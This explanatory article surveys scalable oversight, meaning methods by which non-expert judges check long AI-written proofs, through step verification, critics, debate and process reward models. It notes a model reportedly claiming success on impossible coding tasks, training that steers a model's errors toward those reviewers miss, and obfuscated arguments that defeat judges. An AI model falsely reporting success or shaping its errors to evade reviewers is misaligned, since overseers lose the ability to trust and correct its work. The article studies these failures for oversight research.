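# Overseeing long technical reasoning that reviewers lack the expertise to check

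## The problem of judging a long argument one cannot follow

Large language models now write proofs, software audits and research papers whose conclusions depend on hundreds of linked inferences. The people who must accept or reject this work often do not know the field. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people, or weaker models they trust, supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making limited human attention suffice during training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses such methods in production, so nearly all the evidence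 comes from experiments and theory.

A case from April 2026 shows this problem in a mild form. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an open problem of Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that a single prompt produced "what looked like a right solution". Price sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. One of them, Jared Lichtman of Stanford, had tried to prove the same conjecture and got stuck. Lichtman called the raw text "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. The idea in it was good, but a wrong proof could also have looked right to Price.

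Suppose an administrator at a foundation must decide, without Barreto and Lichtman's help, whether a 200-step proof written by a model earns a prize. A mathematician from a distant field would do somewhat better, though perhaps not by much.

### The people and procedures in a review

The administrator here is the *judge*, the person or model that gives the verdict on the work. Experiments often use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person, because models are cheaper and faster.

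A *step* is one inference, computation or cited result, small enough to assess on its own given what it depends on. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) allows a step to depend on earlier statements in the same proof, on outside literature or the consensus of the field, and on trivial, unwritten rules. Much of the difficulty comes from these dependencies, because a step can read well and still rely on a theorem that does not exist.

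*Outcome-based review* judges only the result, such as whether a number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. *Process-based review* judges the steps that led to the result. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which supervising the intermediate steps could work better than supervising outcomes alone in mathematical reasoning. The administrator has little choice but to use process-based review, since a theorem may be true even if its proof is worthless.

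A *critic* is a model used to find errors in another model's work. Its findings are also claims that the judge has to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found gains only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

In a *debate*, two models dispute a claim before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that telling the truth convincingly would be the winning strategy. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues its case without an opponent and the judge may ask questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and Price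 was in one too.

### Three gaps that experiments mix

To study oversight, researchers need a judge who is worse placed than the models. They have produced that disadvantage in quite different ways.

The simplest way to put a judge at a disadvantage is to withhold *information*. Much of the early debate research did this with reading comprehension, where the debaters held a text and the judge saw only short quotations from it. Giving the judge the text closes that gap. A judge who has every document may still lack the *ability* to carry the reasoning through. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds its experiments on this second gap, with a weaker model consulting stronger ones on questions too hard for it. The third gap is in *domain expertise*, since someone who reasons well may not know a field's results, conventions and common mistakes. Carro, Mester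 and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came close to isolating this gap with 507 decisions by non-experts on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with no text hidden from them.

Results for one kind of gap between judge and debater do not carry over to another. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the same procedures on nine tasks. When the judge could not see the source article, debate beat having the judge answer alone. When the judge could see everything but was a weaker model, debate helped little or not at all. The administrator has the whole proof, so debate's success with hidden text is weak evidence for that case. Carro and colleagues did find that debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy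 did not help. But those judges were choosing between two statements after three turns per side of at most 100 words each, which is much less demanding than judging a 200-step derivation.

Missing expertise can also make a checker seem too strict. One valid proof in Sun's test concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume, without saying so, that such groups are linear (roughly, expressible as matrices). Sun's checking program, which used a language model, could not derive linearity from the general definition and left the proof unverified. A cruder check overlooked this assumption. The program's logic was sound, but it lacked knowledge of the field's convention, which better logic would not have supplied.

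The administrator could perhaps ask a second model to fill in for the missing expert, but agreement between models is poor evidence of expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a 2026 work on encoding expert reasoning for AI evaluation, points out that in geopolitical analysis and health advice, two models can agree with each other while a specialist would disagree with both.

### What novelty takes away

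People who cannot follow an argument usually rely on something outside it. A student can use the answer key, and an engineer can look up the formula or ask the colleague who wrote the textbook.

The administrator's situation also differs from nearly every experiment in the area, because a new result has no known answer that could be used to score the administrator on the day of the decision. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, could score their judges because the questions came from datasets with known answers.

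Earlier literature also becomes scarcer, which is a problem for models that check proofs as well as for people. When Sun had a model assess whole proofs at once, it caught the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The other two used a rigorous-looking form to present false mathematical facts from areas the model did not know.

Price was lucky that several experts had already spent time on his problem. The fluid-flow proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) drew the attention of leading mathematicians, but even so, one specialist told NPR that the paper was "not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

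Writing style used to help reviewers a little. Terence Tao observes in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians tended to write badly and emphasize the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal".

### The arithmetic of length

If each of the 200 steps is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole proof has only a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of being right, and it contains two wrong steps on average. For a 95% chance that all 200 steps are right, the author's error rate must be no higher than about one in 3,900 steps.

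The longer a proof is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument to Hume and note that with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to fail.

The checker's errors accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, again independently, about 13% of flawless 200-step proofs will get no flags. A judge who rejects every flagged proof will therefore reject the other 87%.

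| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Each cell is the chance that a proof contains no wrong step if the rate is the author's error rate. If the rate is the checker's false-alarm rate, the cell is the chance that the checker flags nothing in a sound proof.

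Checking fewer steps reduces the false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real error. If exactly one of the 200 steps is wrong and the judge picks steps at random, the judge must check 190 of them for a 95% chance of including the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues describe the general tradeoff, in which every added check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. In their model, a single failed check ends the review, so their guarantee for a true claim is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. This product shrinks fast as rounds are added.

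Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they may come in clumps. Clumping makes an error-free proof more likely. If 1% of steps are wrong but the wrong ones come ten at a time, because they share a bad premise, a 200-step proof has no error about 82% of the time. But when a clump does occur, the damage is wider. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of OpenAI's October 2026 preprints led the company to withdraw three.

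Viteri and DeDeo treat a proof as a network of claims in which some conclusions have more than one line of support. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, a single chain of 200 steps fails about 2% of the time, whereas two independent lines of 100 steps, either of which would suffice, both fail about 0.01% of the time. Where such redundancy exists, it answers Hume. However, their wider model describes how mathematicians come to *believe* a proof, and they say that the same kind of network can support false beliefs as well as true ones.

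The administrator should worry most about dependence between the author's errors and the checker's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted work in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma shared by the proposing model and the verifying model would pass undetected. Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the errors are independent, so it would then give far too low an estimate of the chance that a mistake gets through.

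Reviewers who save effort by checking only the steps that look difficult may miss many errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the incorrect proofs it examined often failed at steps with trivial logical errors that a competent person would not have made.

### False acceptance and false rejection

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of invalid work that reviewers accept, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of valid work that they reject. Assessing a review requires both rates, because a judge who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

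Sun's checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs in the test and failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones (27%). The sample of invalid proofs is small, and a checker that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject all 10 about one time in 18.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 contained critical mistakes. This is a false acceptance rate of about 15%. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five gradings eliminated the problem. Newer models may well do better, but the effect of such a rate depends heavily on how many of the submitted proofs are valid. If 10 of 100 proofs are valid and the checker passes all of those, it also passes about 13 of the 90 invalid ones, so more than half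 of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

False acceptance mostly harms the people who later build on the theorem, run the audited software or rely on the safety analysis, and the judge may never hear about it. False rejection denies the author credit and the field a result, and it tends to go unnoticed because nobody rechecks rejected work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who says of one AI-written paper that as a journal editor he would have sent it "straight into the bin" as unintelligible. He may be right about the writing, but the theorem he would have rejected could still be correct. When someone does investigate a flagged problem, the work takes hours of expert time, even if the proof survives.

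### Mistakes that training has selected

The errors considered so far are honest mistakes, which occur whether or not the reviewer is good at spotting them. Training a model on human approval can change this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors remaining after such training concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

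In a made-up example, a reviewer catches 90% of sign errors and 10% of misapplied theorems. The model makes both equally often, so the reviewer catches half of all errors. Training then discourages the errors the reviewer caught. If the next batch has the same mix of errors as those the reviewer missed, 90% of them are misapplied theorems. The reviewer, though just as skilled, now catches only 18% of errors, and so sees what looks like an improved model.

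This can happen without any intention to deceive, and Bowkis and colleagues set aside models that pursue hidden goals. Their case rests more on argument than on measurement. They do cite a developer's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but this is evidence of false reports of success, not of a drift toward errors that reviewers miss. Kenton and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by letting a consultant model choose which answer to defend. The weaker judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Rewards from such a judge would reinforce wrong answers along with right ones. The experiment used models as judges and involved no training, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

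It does mean that a reviewer's good record against human mistakes is thin evidence about a model trained to satisfy reviewers.

The administrator first splits the proof into steps and checks each one, then searches for errors and confirms that the reported ones are real. Two models can debate a point that stays in dispute, although length leaves room for *obfuscated arguments*, whose errors neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate. If someone has translated the proof into a formal language, a proof assistant, a program that checks such proofs mechanically, can check the logic. Trust in these procedures should depend on measurement, for example by *sandwiching*, which tests non-expert judges on questions that experts can answer later. The administrator then decides what to accept with the expert time available. Developers may later use the verdicts to train the next model, which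 starts the selection of errors again.

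## Splitting the argument into steps and checking each one

When the administrator's 200-step proof arrives as ordinary prose, it is hard to see which parts depend on which. A sentence on page nine may rely on a definition from page two, a lemma from page six and a theorem the author never names, and anyone checking that sentence needs all three. So someone first has to list the claims, record which earlier claims each one uses, and attach the definitions and assumptions that apply at that point.

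*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives this bookkeeping a fixed format. *Pseudo-formalization* copies the organization of a formal proof but keeps ordinary mathematical language. It splits the proof into modules, each of which states its premises, conclusion and argument. One diagram records which other modules' conclusions each module uses. It may not contain loops, because a loop would be a circular argument. A second diagram records scope, so a lemma in a section that opens with "let S be a finite set" inherits that assumption. Each module may inherit from at most one parent, because the assumptions of two parents could conflict.

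A language model does the rewriting and then checks each module in a separate call, a step called *block verification*. In each call, the model receives the module's premises and argument, along with the statements of the other modules it uses. Assuming those statements are true, the model checks only whether the conclusion follows. If every module really is valid and there are no loops in how the modules depend on each other, the theorem follows from the premises.

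### A short proof with a flawed lemma

Here is a made-up theorem: if S is a finite, nonempty set of nonzero integers, and no two of its members add up to zero, then the sum of all its members is not zero either.

The proof has four sentences. If a number is in S, its negative is not, because the two would add up to zero. So all members of S have the same sign. Numbers with the same sign cannot add up to zero. Therefore the members of S do not add up to zero.

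| Module | Conclusion | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | If d is in S, then −d is not | The assumptions about S |
| B | All members of S have the same sign | A |
| C | Nonzero numbers with the same sign do not add up to zero | Nothing further |
| D | The members of S do not add up to zero | B and C |

A and C pass. D also passes, because the checker takes B as given. To test B, the checker looks for a set that meets the assumptions and satisfies A but contains both positive and negative numbers. The set {1, −2} works, so B fails. A only rules out having both a number and its negative in the set, which is much weaker than what B claims. The theorem is also false, since 1, 2 and −3 add up to zero although no two of them do.

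Barkallah and colleagues found this same mistake in a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An earlier result showed only that a set could not contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used it as if it showed that all the set's nonzero elements had the same sign. Block verification flagged the lemma.

The rewriting itself could have hidden the mistake. Suppose the model that rewrote the four sentences had filled the gap by adding "S contains only positive numbers" to the assumptions. All four modules would pass, but the administrator would have a valid proof of a different and nearly useless theorem. Barkallah and colleagues therefore forbid the rewriting model to repair or strengthen anything, and they add a check that compares each module with the original text. Leaving out this comparison made the results only slightly worse on competition problems, but those solutions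 averaged about nine steps. A 200-step proof offers many more chances for such a repair.

### How much context a step needs

Language models tend to do worse at a task as the text in front of them grows, which is a good reason not to give them the whole proof at once. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if no part of a module is longer than L and scopes nest no deeper than D, the text needed for one check has a length of at most about L(L + D + 1), however many modules there are. Doubling the proof then doubles the number of checks without making any of them longer. The theorem doesn't limit how often the checker is wrong, and false alarms still accumulate over modules as they do over steps.

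Checkers also make more mistakes when they see too little context. Barkallah and colleagues measured this on *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark by Pandit and colleagues with 200 model-written solutions to 80 competition problems and a correctness label on every step. When GPT-5.4 mini saw only the problem statement and one step, it caught fewer of the wrong steps than when it also saw the full solution, and more of its flags were mistaken. Some of this loss comes from the benchmark's rule that a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error, which a checker can't detect without seeing the earlier step. Even without that rule, a checker would need context to judge some steps. In the made-up proof, for example, it can't judge "all members of S have the same sign" without knowing what S is.

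Showing the full solution and asking about one step at a time took about 56 calls per solution to catch only as many wrong steps as a single reading of the whole solution. Grading the rewritten proof in one call beat grading the original in one call, so reorganizing the proof seems to help even without many small questions.

With eight runs each, the modular method and the whole-solution reading both caught around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. The modular method did better on these, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and flagged several other places per paper. Some of those flags may mark real errors that the authors never mentioned.

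They also tested 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, for which mathematicians had written referee reports. With the stronger GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of the 24 errors, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading. About three in four flags were correct with either method. More runs raised the modular method's share to 71%, which still left more than a quarter of the errors undetected.

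The method also depends heavily on a final call that decides which flags are serious. When the researchers made that call accept every flag, results on Hard2Verify fell below those from simply reading the whole solution. In the full method, this call can also regrade the original steps and add errors that the module checks missed, so the good results do not come from local checking alone.

Sun requires more of the checker, which must write out each step in greater detail and list everything the step depends on. A ledger records every outside theorem. A step stays *open* until each of these theorems has a proof or a precise source and the checker has confirmed that it applies. To call a step *flawed*, the checker must identify a specific flaw, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then recheck that finding. A proof fails if any step stays open.

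A checker can fail to verify a valid proof when it lacks context. Sun's checker at first left a valid subgroup proof unverified, but verified it once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

It is less clear whether the detailed record-keeping is worth the extra work. Sun's full method judged 18 of the 21 test proofs correctly, and so did a simpler version that read the proof sentence by sentence without the lists. The simpler version wrongly rejected one fewer valid proof but accepted one invalid proof, a difference too small to show which version is better. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that the model had been exposed to public material about these proofs. If so, the test is weak evidence of how well any of these methods would work on a new proof.

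### Separate judges for calculations and citations

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) presents a system that checks each step of an answer according to how that step is justified. The system rewrites the answer as a sequence of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a computation, a citation or a fact given in the problem. One judge redoes computations from scratch, another checks that a cited result exists and covers the change, and a third compares supposed facts with the problem's wording. A separate judge examines the starting state, because an author could otherwise add a convenient assumption there.

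The central rule is that a justification must account for the *entire* change in state. In the made-up proof, the state before module B contains "d and −d are not both in S", and the state after it contains "all members have the same sign". No computation or theorem derives the second statement from the first, so the new line is unjustified.

Saldivar and Slivinski expected this format to help with unstated premises and invented citations, and to make little difference for other mistakes. They tested it on 95 proofs from 15 domains, including biology and economics, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search judged the proofs both in Theoria's format and by reading each one whole.

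| Planted error | Theoria | Whole-proof judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The prediction held, though the judges caught nearly all the errors in the last three rows, so there was little room for a difference. A model generated the planted errors, and nobody tuned them to get past Theoria's judges.

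The advantage disappeared on ordinary answers. Theoria accepted answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and 96 of them matched the key (91.4%). Two whole-answer judges, each limited to its 105 most confident acceptances, got 97 and 98 right. The better argument for step checking here, it seems to me, is that it adds a second opinion with different mistakes. Theoria and the judge based on Claude Opus shared only two wrong acceptances, and when both had to accept, 74 of 77 answers were right. However, all of these figures are based on final answers, so a bad argument that reached the right answer counted as a success.

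Outside mathematics, Theoria accepted 34 answers on a set of 65 graduate-level science questions, and 33 of them were right. It did not accept 26 other correct answers because it could not put their reasoning into checkable steps. In organic chemistry it accepted only 7 of 22. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that experimental science would need further kinds of justification, such as measurement and statistical inference. An administrator with a proposed chemical synthesis instead of a proof would often get no verdict.

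### Models trained to score steps

The checkers so far were general-purpose models following instructions. A *process reward model* is instead trained to score each step of a solution. Training it requires many steps already labelled right or wrong.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers have obtained these labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues scaled up the step-level approach with human annotators, who produced the roughly 800,000 step labels in the PRM800K dataset. Labelling steps by hand was expensive even for short solutions.

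*Math-Shepherd*, by Wang and colleagues, labels steps without human annotators. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label reflects how often the model reaches the known answer. This measures how promising the step is, which can differ from whether it is valid, because the model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a sound one.

These labels become less reliable as the reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model gets each remaining step right 98% of the time and must get all of them right to reach the answer. If 100 steps remain after a sound step, the model will reach the answer only about 13% of the time. Eight attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and the sound step would then be labeled as bad. The method cannot be used on the administrator's proof at all, because a proof has no final answer to compare with.

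LeanPRM trains a checker on proof steps labelled using the proof assistant Lean. A model writes each proof as sentences paired with lines of Lean code, without access to Lean's output, so its mistakes remain in the proof. Lean then checks the lines in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later steps count as incorrect. A second model discards cases in which the code failed but the mathematics was sound. This produces 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation. The trained checker reads only the sentences, not the Lean code.

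The "correct" labels look reliable, but the "incorrect" labels look less so. In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled "correct" and found no error in 20 of 47 labeled "incorrect". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the code. In each of the two largest kinds they kept, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

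The labels were useful for training, even if they were noisy. A small model with four billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs after training on LeanPRM, compared with 60.3% after training on the human labels of PRM800K and 48.2% before either. On Hard2Verify, the model scored 72.8 after training on LeanPRM and 63.1 after training on the human labels. Training on the human labels gave better results on *ProcessBench*, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

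#### From step scores to a verdict

When a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, the scores must then be combined into one verdict, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

| Proof | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, all scored 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 20 steps, one scored 0.05 and the rest 0.98 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 200 steps, all scored 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
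| 200 steps, one scored 0.05 and the rest 0.98 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores is justified if each score is the true probability that a step is right, given that all earlier steps are right. The product is then exactly the probability that the whole proof is right, even if the steps are not independent. But small errors in the scores compound. If the model gives 0.98 to steps that are right 99.9% of the time, the product for 200 steps is under 2%, when the true figure is 82%. This is why, in the table, the short proof with one almost certainly wrong step ranks above the long proof in which no step looks suspicious.

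Taking the minimum avoids that reversal, but it treats 200 slightly doubtful steps as no worse than one. A single mistaken low score can also lower the score of the whole proof, and a longer proof gives the scorer more chances to make that mistake. LeanPRM's checker labels each step yes or no and must reject a proof if it rejects any step, which is equivalent to taking the minimum.

Averaging over the steps does not solve this, because one bad step barely changes the average. In the last row of the table, the geometric mean is about 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the proof without a bad step. The administrator would do better to use the scores to decide which steps to check than to compare proofs of different lengths by a single number.

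### Finding the first error

An administrator who learns only that a proof is wrong can do little, but knowing where the error is at least gives an expert somewhere to start.

ProcessBench and DeltaBench, presented at a 2025 conference, made finding the earliest error a standard test. ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, from grade-school to olympiad level, and DeltaBench covers long chains of model reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that these tests were difficult even for strong process reward models.

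General-purpose models have since become much better at it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ProcessBench, the four scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on a measure that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions. On Hard2Verify, their *balanced accuracy* was 81% to 86%. This is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed solutions rejected. It measures only the verdict on the whole solution, so a model can score well while pointing to the wrong step.

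Scores are lower on tests that require the exact location of the first error. On PRMBench, the same four models found it in 47% to 49% of cases. The small model trained on LeanPRM scored 47.4%, so I suspect that unclear labels or conventions limit all of their scores. On the held-out LeanPRM proofs, the four models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of cases. In one set of runs, all four mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs. Some of these cases depend on Lean's conventions, but the overlap is still a reason not to treat four agreeing models as four independent reviewers.

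An error may also not become visible until well after the step where it was made. Suppose the made-up proof continues for fifty more steps before a line that adds 1, 2 and −3. The contradiction appears in that line, but the addition is correct and the fault is in module B. A checker that moves forward and stops at the first step it rejects may wrongly identify the addition as the error.

For each step, Wang and colleagues check whether the earlier steps support it and whether it supports the next one. When the two results disagree, their method splits the passage into smaller pieces, then tries repairing the suspect steps one at a time to see which repair removes the conflict.

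Longer reasoning was harder to check in the experiments, which used Llama 3.3 70B as the checker on an arithmetic task with adjustable reasoning depth. As the problem size rose from 2 to 8, a forward-only checker's score fell from 99% to 47%, and the two-way method's fell from 98% to 57%.

On medical reasoning, the two-way method found more of the errors but accepted fewer correct arguments. With one Qwen model, it located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for the forward-only checker, but its accuracy on correct arguments was 71.1%, compared with 81.8%. These experiments used models well behind current ones. The evidence that visible errors often come late is also indirect, since it is mainly that a method designed to look for such errors performed better.

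Checking a proof may require a less powerful model than writing one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest small model to 87.7% for the best large one. The small models changed their verdicts more often when asked again, and they accepted more flawed proofs. Sometimes a small model repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

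Naik and colleagues improved proof checking by varying the instructions. They had a model search for prompts, and with a set of 12, one small model identified all but 3 of 140 known errors. One prompt makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. With these prompts, the model also rejected many correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set in which a proof passes if at least 8 of 12 calls accept it. On one dataset, this raised the balanced accuracy of the weakest small model from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the large models.

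One prompt that told models to grade proofs step by step made them reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that the models missed a proof's larger structure, which can resolve an apparent inconsistency between two steps. A written record of what each step depends on, which a prompt alone does not provide, might prevent some of these rejections.

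### Where the expertise comes from

All of these checkers depend on human expertise. Annotators labelled the steps in PRM800K, and mathematicians built the library that Lean relies on. Naik and colleagues tuned their prompts on problems with human grades, reference solutions and grading rubrics. An administrator who cannot find one expert to read a proof is unlikely to find enough experts to label thousands of steps in the same field.

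Ideally, a checker could learn where labels are plentiful and then work where they are scarce. There is modest evidence for this within competition mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had their small trained models choose one proof from 16 attempts at each olympiad problem. The model trained on LeanPRM picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The model trained on PRM800K did so 33.2% of the time, and it accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although human graders had marked only about 30% as correct.

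Lean can replace annotators only where someone has already put the relevant mathematics into its library. About 98% of the LeanPRM proofs come from two collections, and their statements are mostly from algebra, inequalities and number theory. A new field with its own objects would be missing from both the library and the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same proofs with labels from another model, so part of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

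Splitting the argument lowers the expertise that some checks require. A checker can notice an unstated premise or a nonexistent citation mostly by comparing texts and looking things up, and Theoria did better on these faults. Deciding whether a real theorem applies to an unfamiliar object takes knowledge of the field, and Theoria had no advantage there. The administrator could reasonably trust a step checker that reports a missing source, but should be more careful when it approves the use of a specialized theorem.

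A small number of research-level labels exist, such as the 24 errors from referee reports and authors' own corrections. They are enough to show that a checker does worse on research papers than on competition problems, but far too few to train a checker for each field.

### Faults that survive every step check

A proof can be valid at every step and still prove the wrong statement, for example if its author misreads "at most" as "at least" at the beginning. Saldivar and Slivinski have a judge compare the starting state with the problem, but acknowledge that subtle misreadings can go unnoticed. For their referee-report test, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check of whether the theorem being proved matched the problem. The administrator can at least attempt this comparison personally, since it involves one statement rather than 200 steps.

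A word's meaning can also shift between steps. If "stable" means one thing in step 12 and something slightly different in step 150, each step may be acceptable under the meaning it uses.

Checking each step can fail to reveal that an argument is unfinished. One of the LeanPRM proofs was supposed to show that two numbers with a certain property exist. The author derived an inequality, introduced a symbol for a sum in step 19 and wrote nothing more. Four commercial models and the checker trained on human labels accepted all nineteen steps. Each step was correct, but together they did not prove the theorem. A list of modules helps here, because the last module has to derive the theorem from the others. Similarly, reviewers tend to overlook a missing case, which becomes visible only if a module includes the claim that the cases are complete.

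A wrong overall approach is the hardest of these faults to catch. An engineering report might correctly calculate whether a bridge can carry a stationary load when the real danger is wind. "The load is stationary" would appear among the premises, and every module would follow from it. No step checker would object, because step checkers take the premises as given. But because the premises are now listed in plain language, an engineer could read them in a few minutes without going through the calculations.

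## Searching for errors and confirming the ones found

A step checker gives the administrator a list of suspected errors, some of which will be false alarms. One real, serious error is enough to reject the proof. Checking a suspected error is usually much less work than searching 200 steps for one, and far less than establishing that there are none. Several review systems now use this difference by having one model report errors, often wrongly, and another check each report.

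### Objections a non-expert can settle

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written solution to an olympiad problem about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the claim that every cut must run all the way across, so the pieces form parallel strips. Expert annotators had marked the solution as valid, but this claim is false. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the lower half is then cut in two vertically, no three pieces share a corner, and the pieces are not parallel strips. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by drawing it, although the annotators had missed it.

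A counterexample can settle a point for a reader who doesn't know the underlying theory. One of ten AI-written proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026 concerns games whose two players share an entangled quantum state. In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) objected to its proof of one lemma. As they read it, a procedure must continue whenever the average chance of winning a round is above a number δ, and must then pick a round that the players lose with probability above δ. Suppose there are two rounds, the players win each 95% of the time, and δ is 0.1. The procedure must continue, but it has no round to pick because the players lose each one only 5% of the time.

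Checking that requires no knowledge of quantum mechanics. Sienicki and Sienicki still consider the lemma correct. They think the condition most likely lost a complement sign, the mark that turns "win" into "lose", and say that restoring it repairs the proof. Because one mark can change a claim this much, the administrator should also compare the claim a critic quotes with the original page.

Recomputation works similarly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn preprints invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. Once someone points to the line, a reader who can do the algebra can redo it, then use the list of dependencies to see which other results fail.

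Disputes over advanced theorems are much harder to settle this way. If a critic objects that step 112 applies a theorem to an object that does not meet its conditions, the administrator has to understand the conditions, the object and any well-known version of the theorem with weaker conditions. Sun's checker left the valid subgroup proof unverified because of a condition that specialists take for granted.

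A complaint may also be too vague for anyone to check. When an Information Age writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". As quoted, the reply doesn't identify a faulty step, calculation or source. The administrator should ask for a counterexample, a recalculation or two passages that contradict each other, and save the remaining objections for an expert, who then has one precise question to answer instead of a 200-step proof to check.

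### Early critics and their invented errors

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped people find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that humans had written to mislead. Most of the source passages were short and the reviewers could read them in full, so the reviewers lacked time or attention more than expertise.

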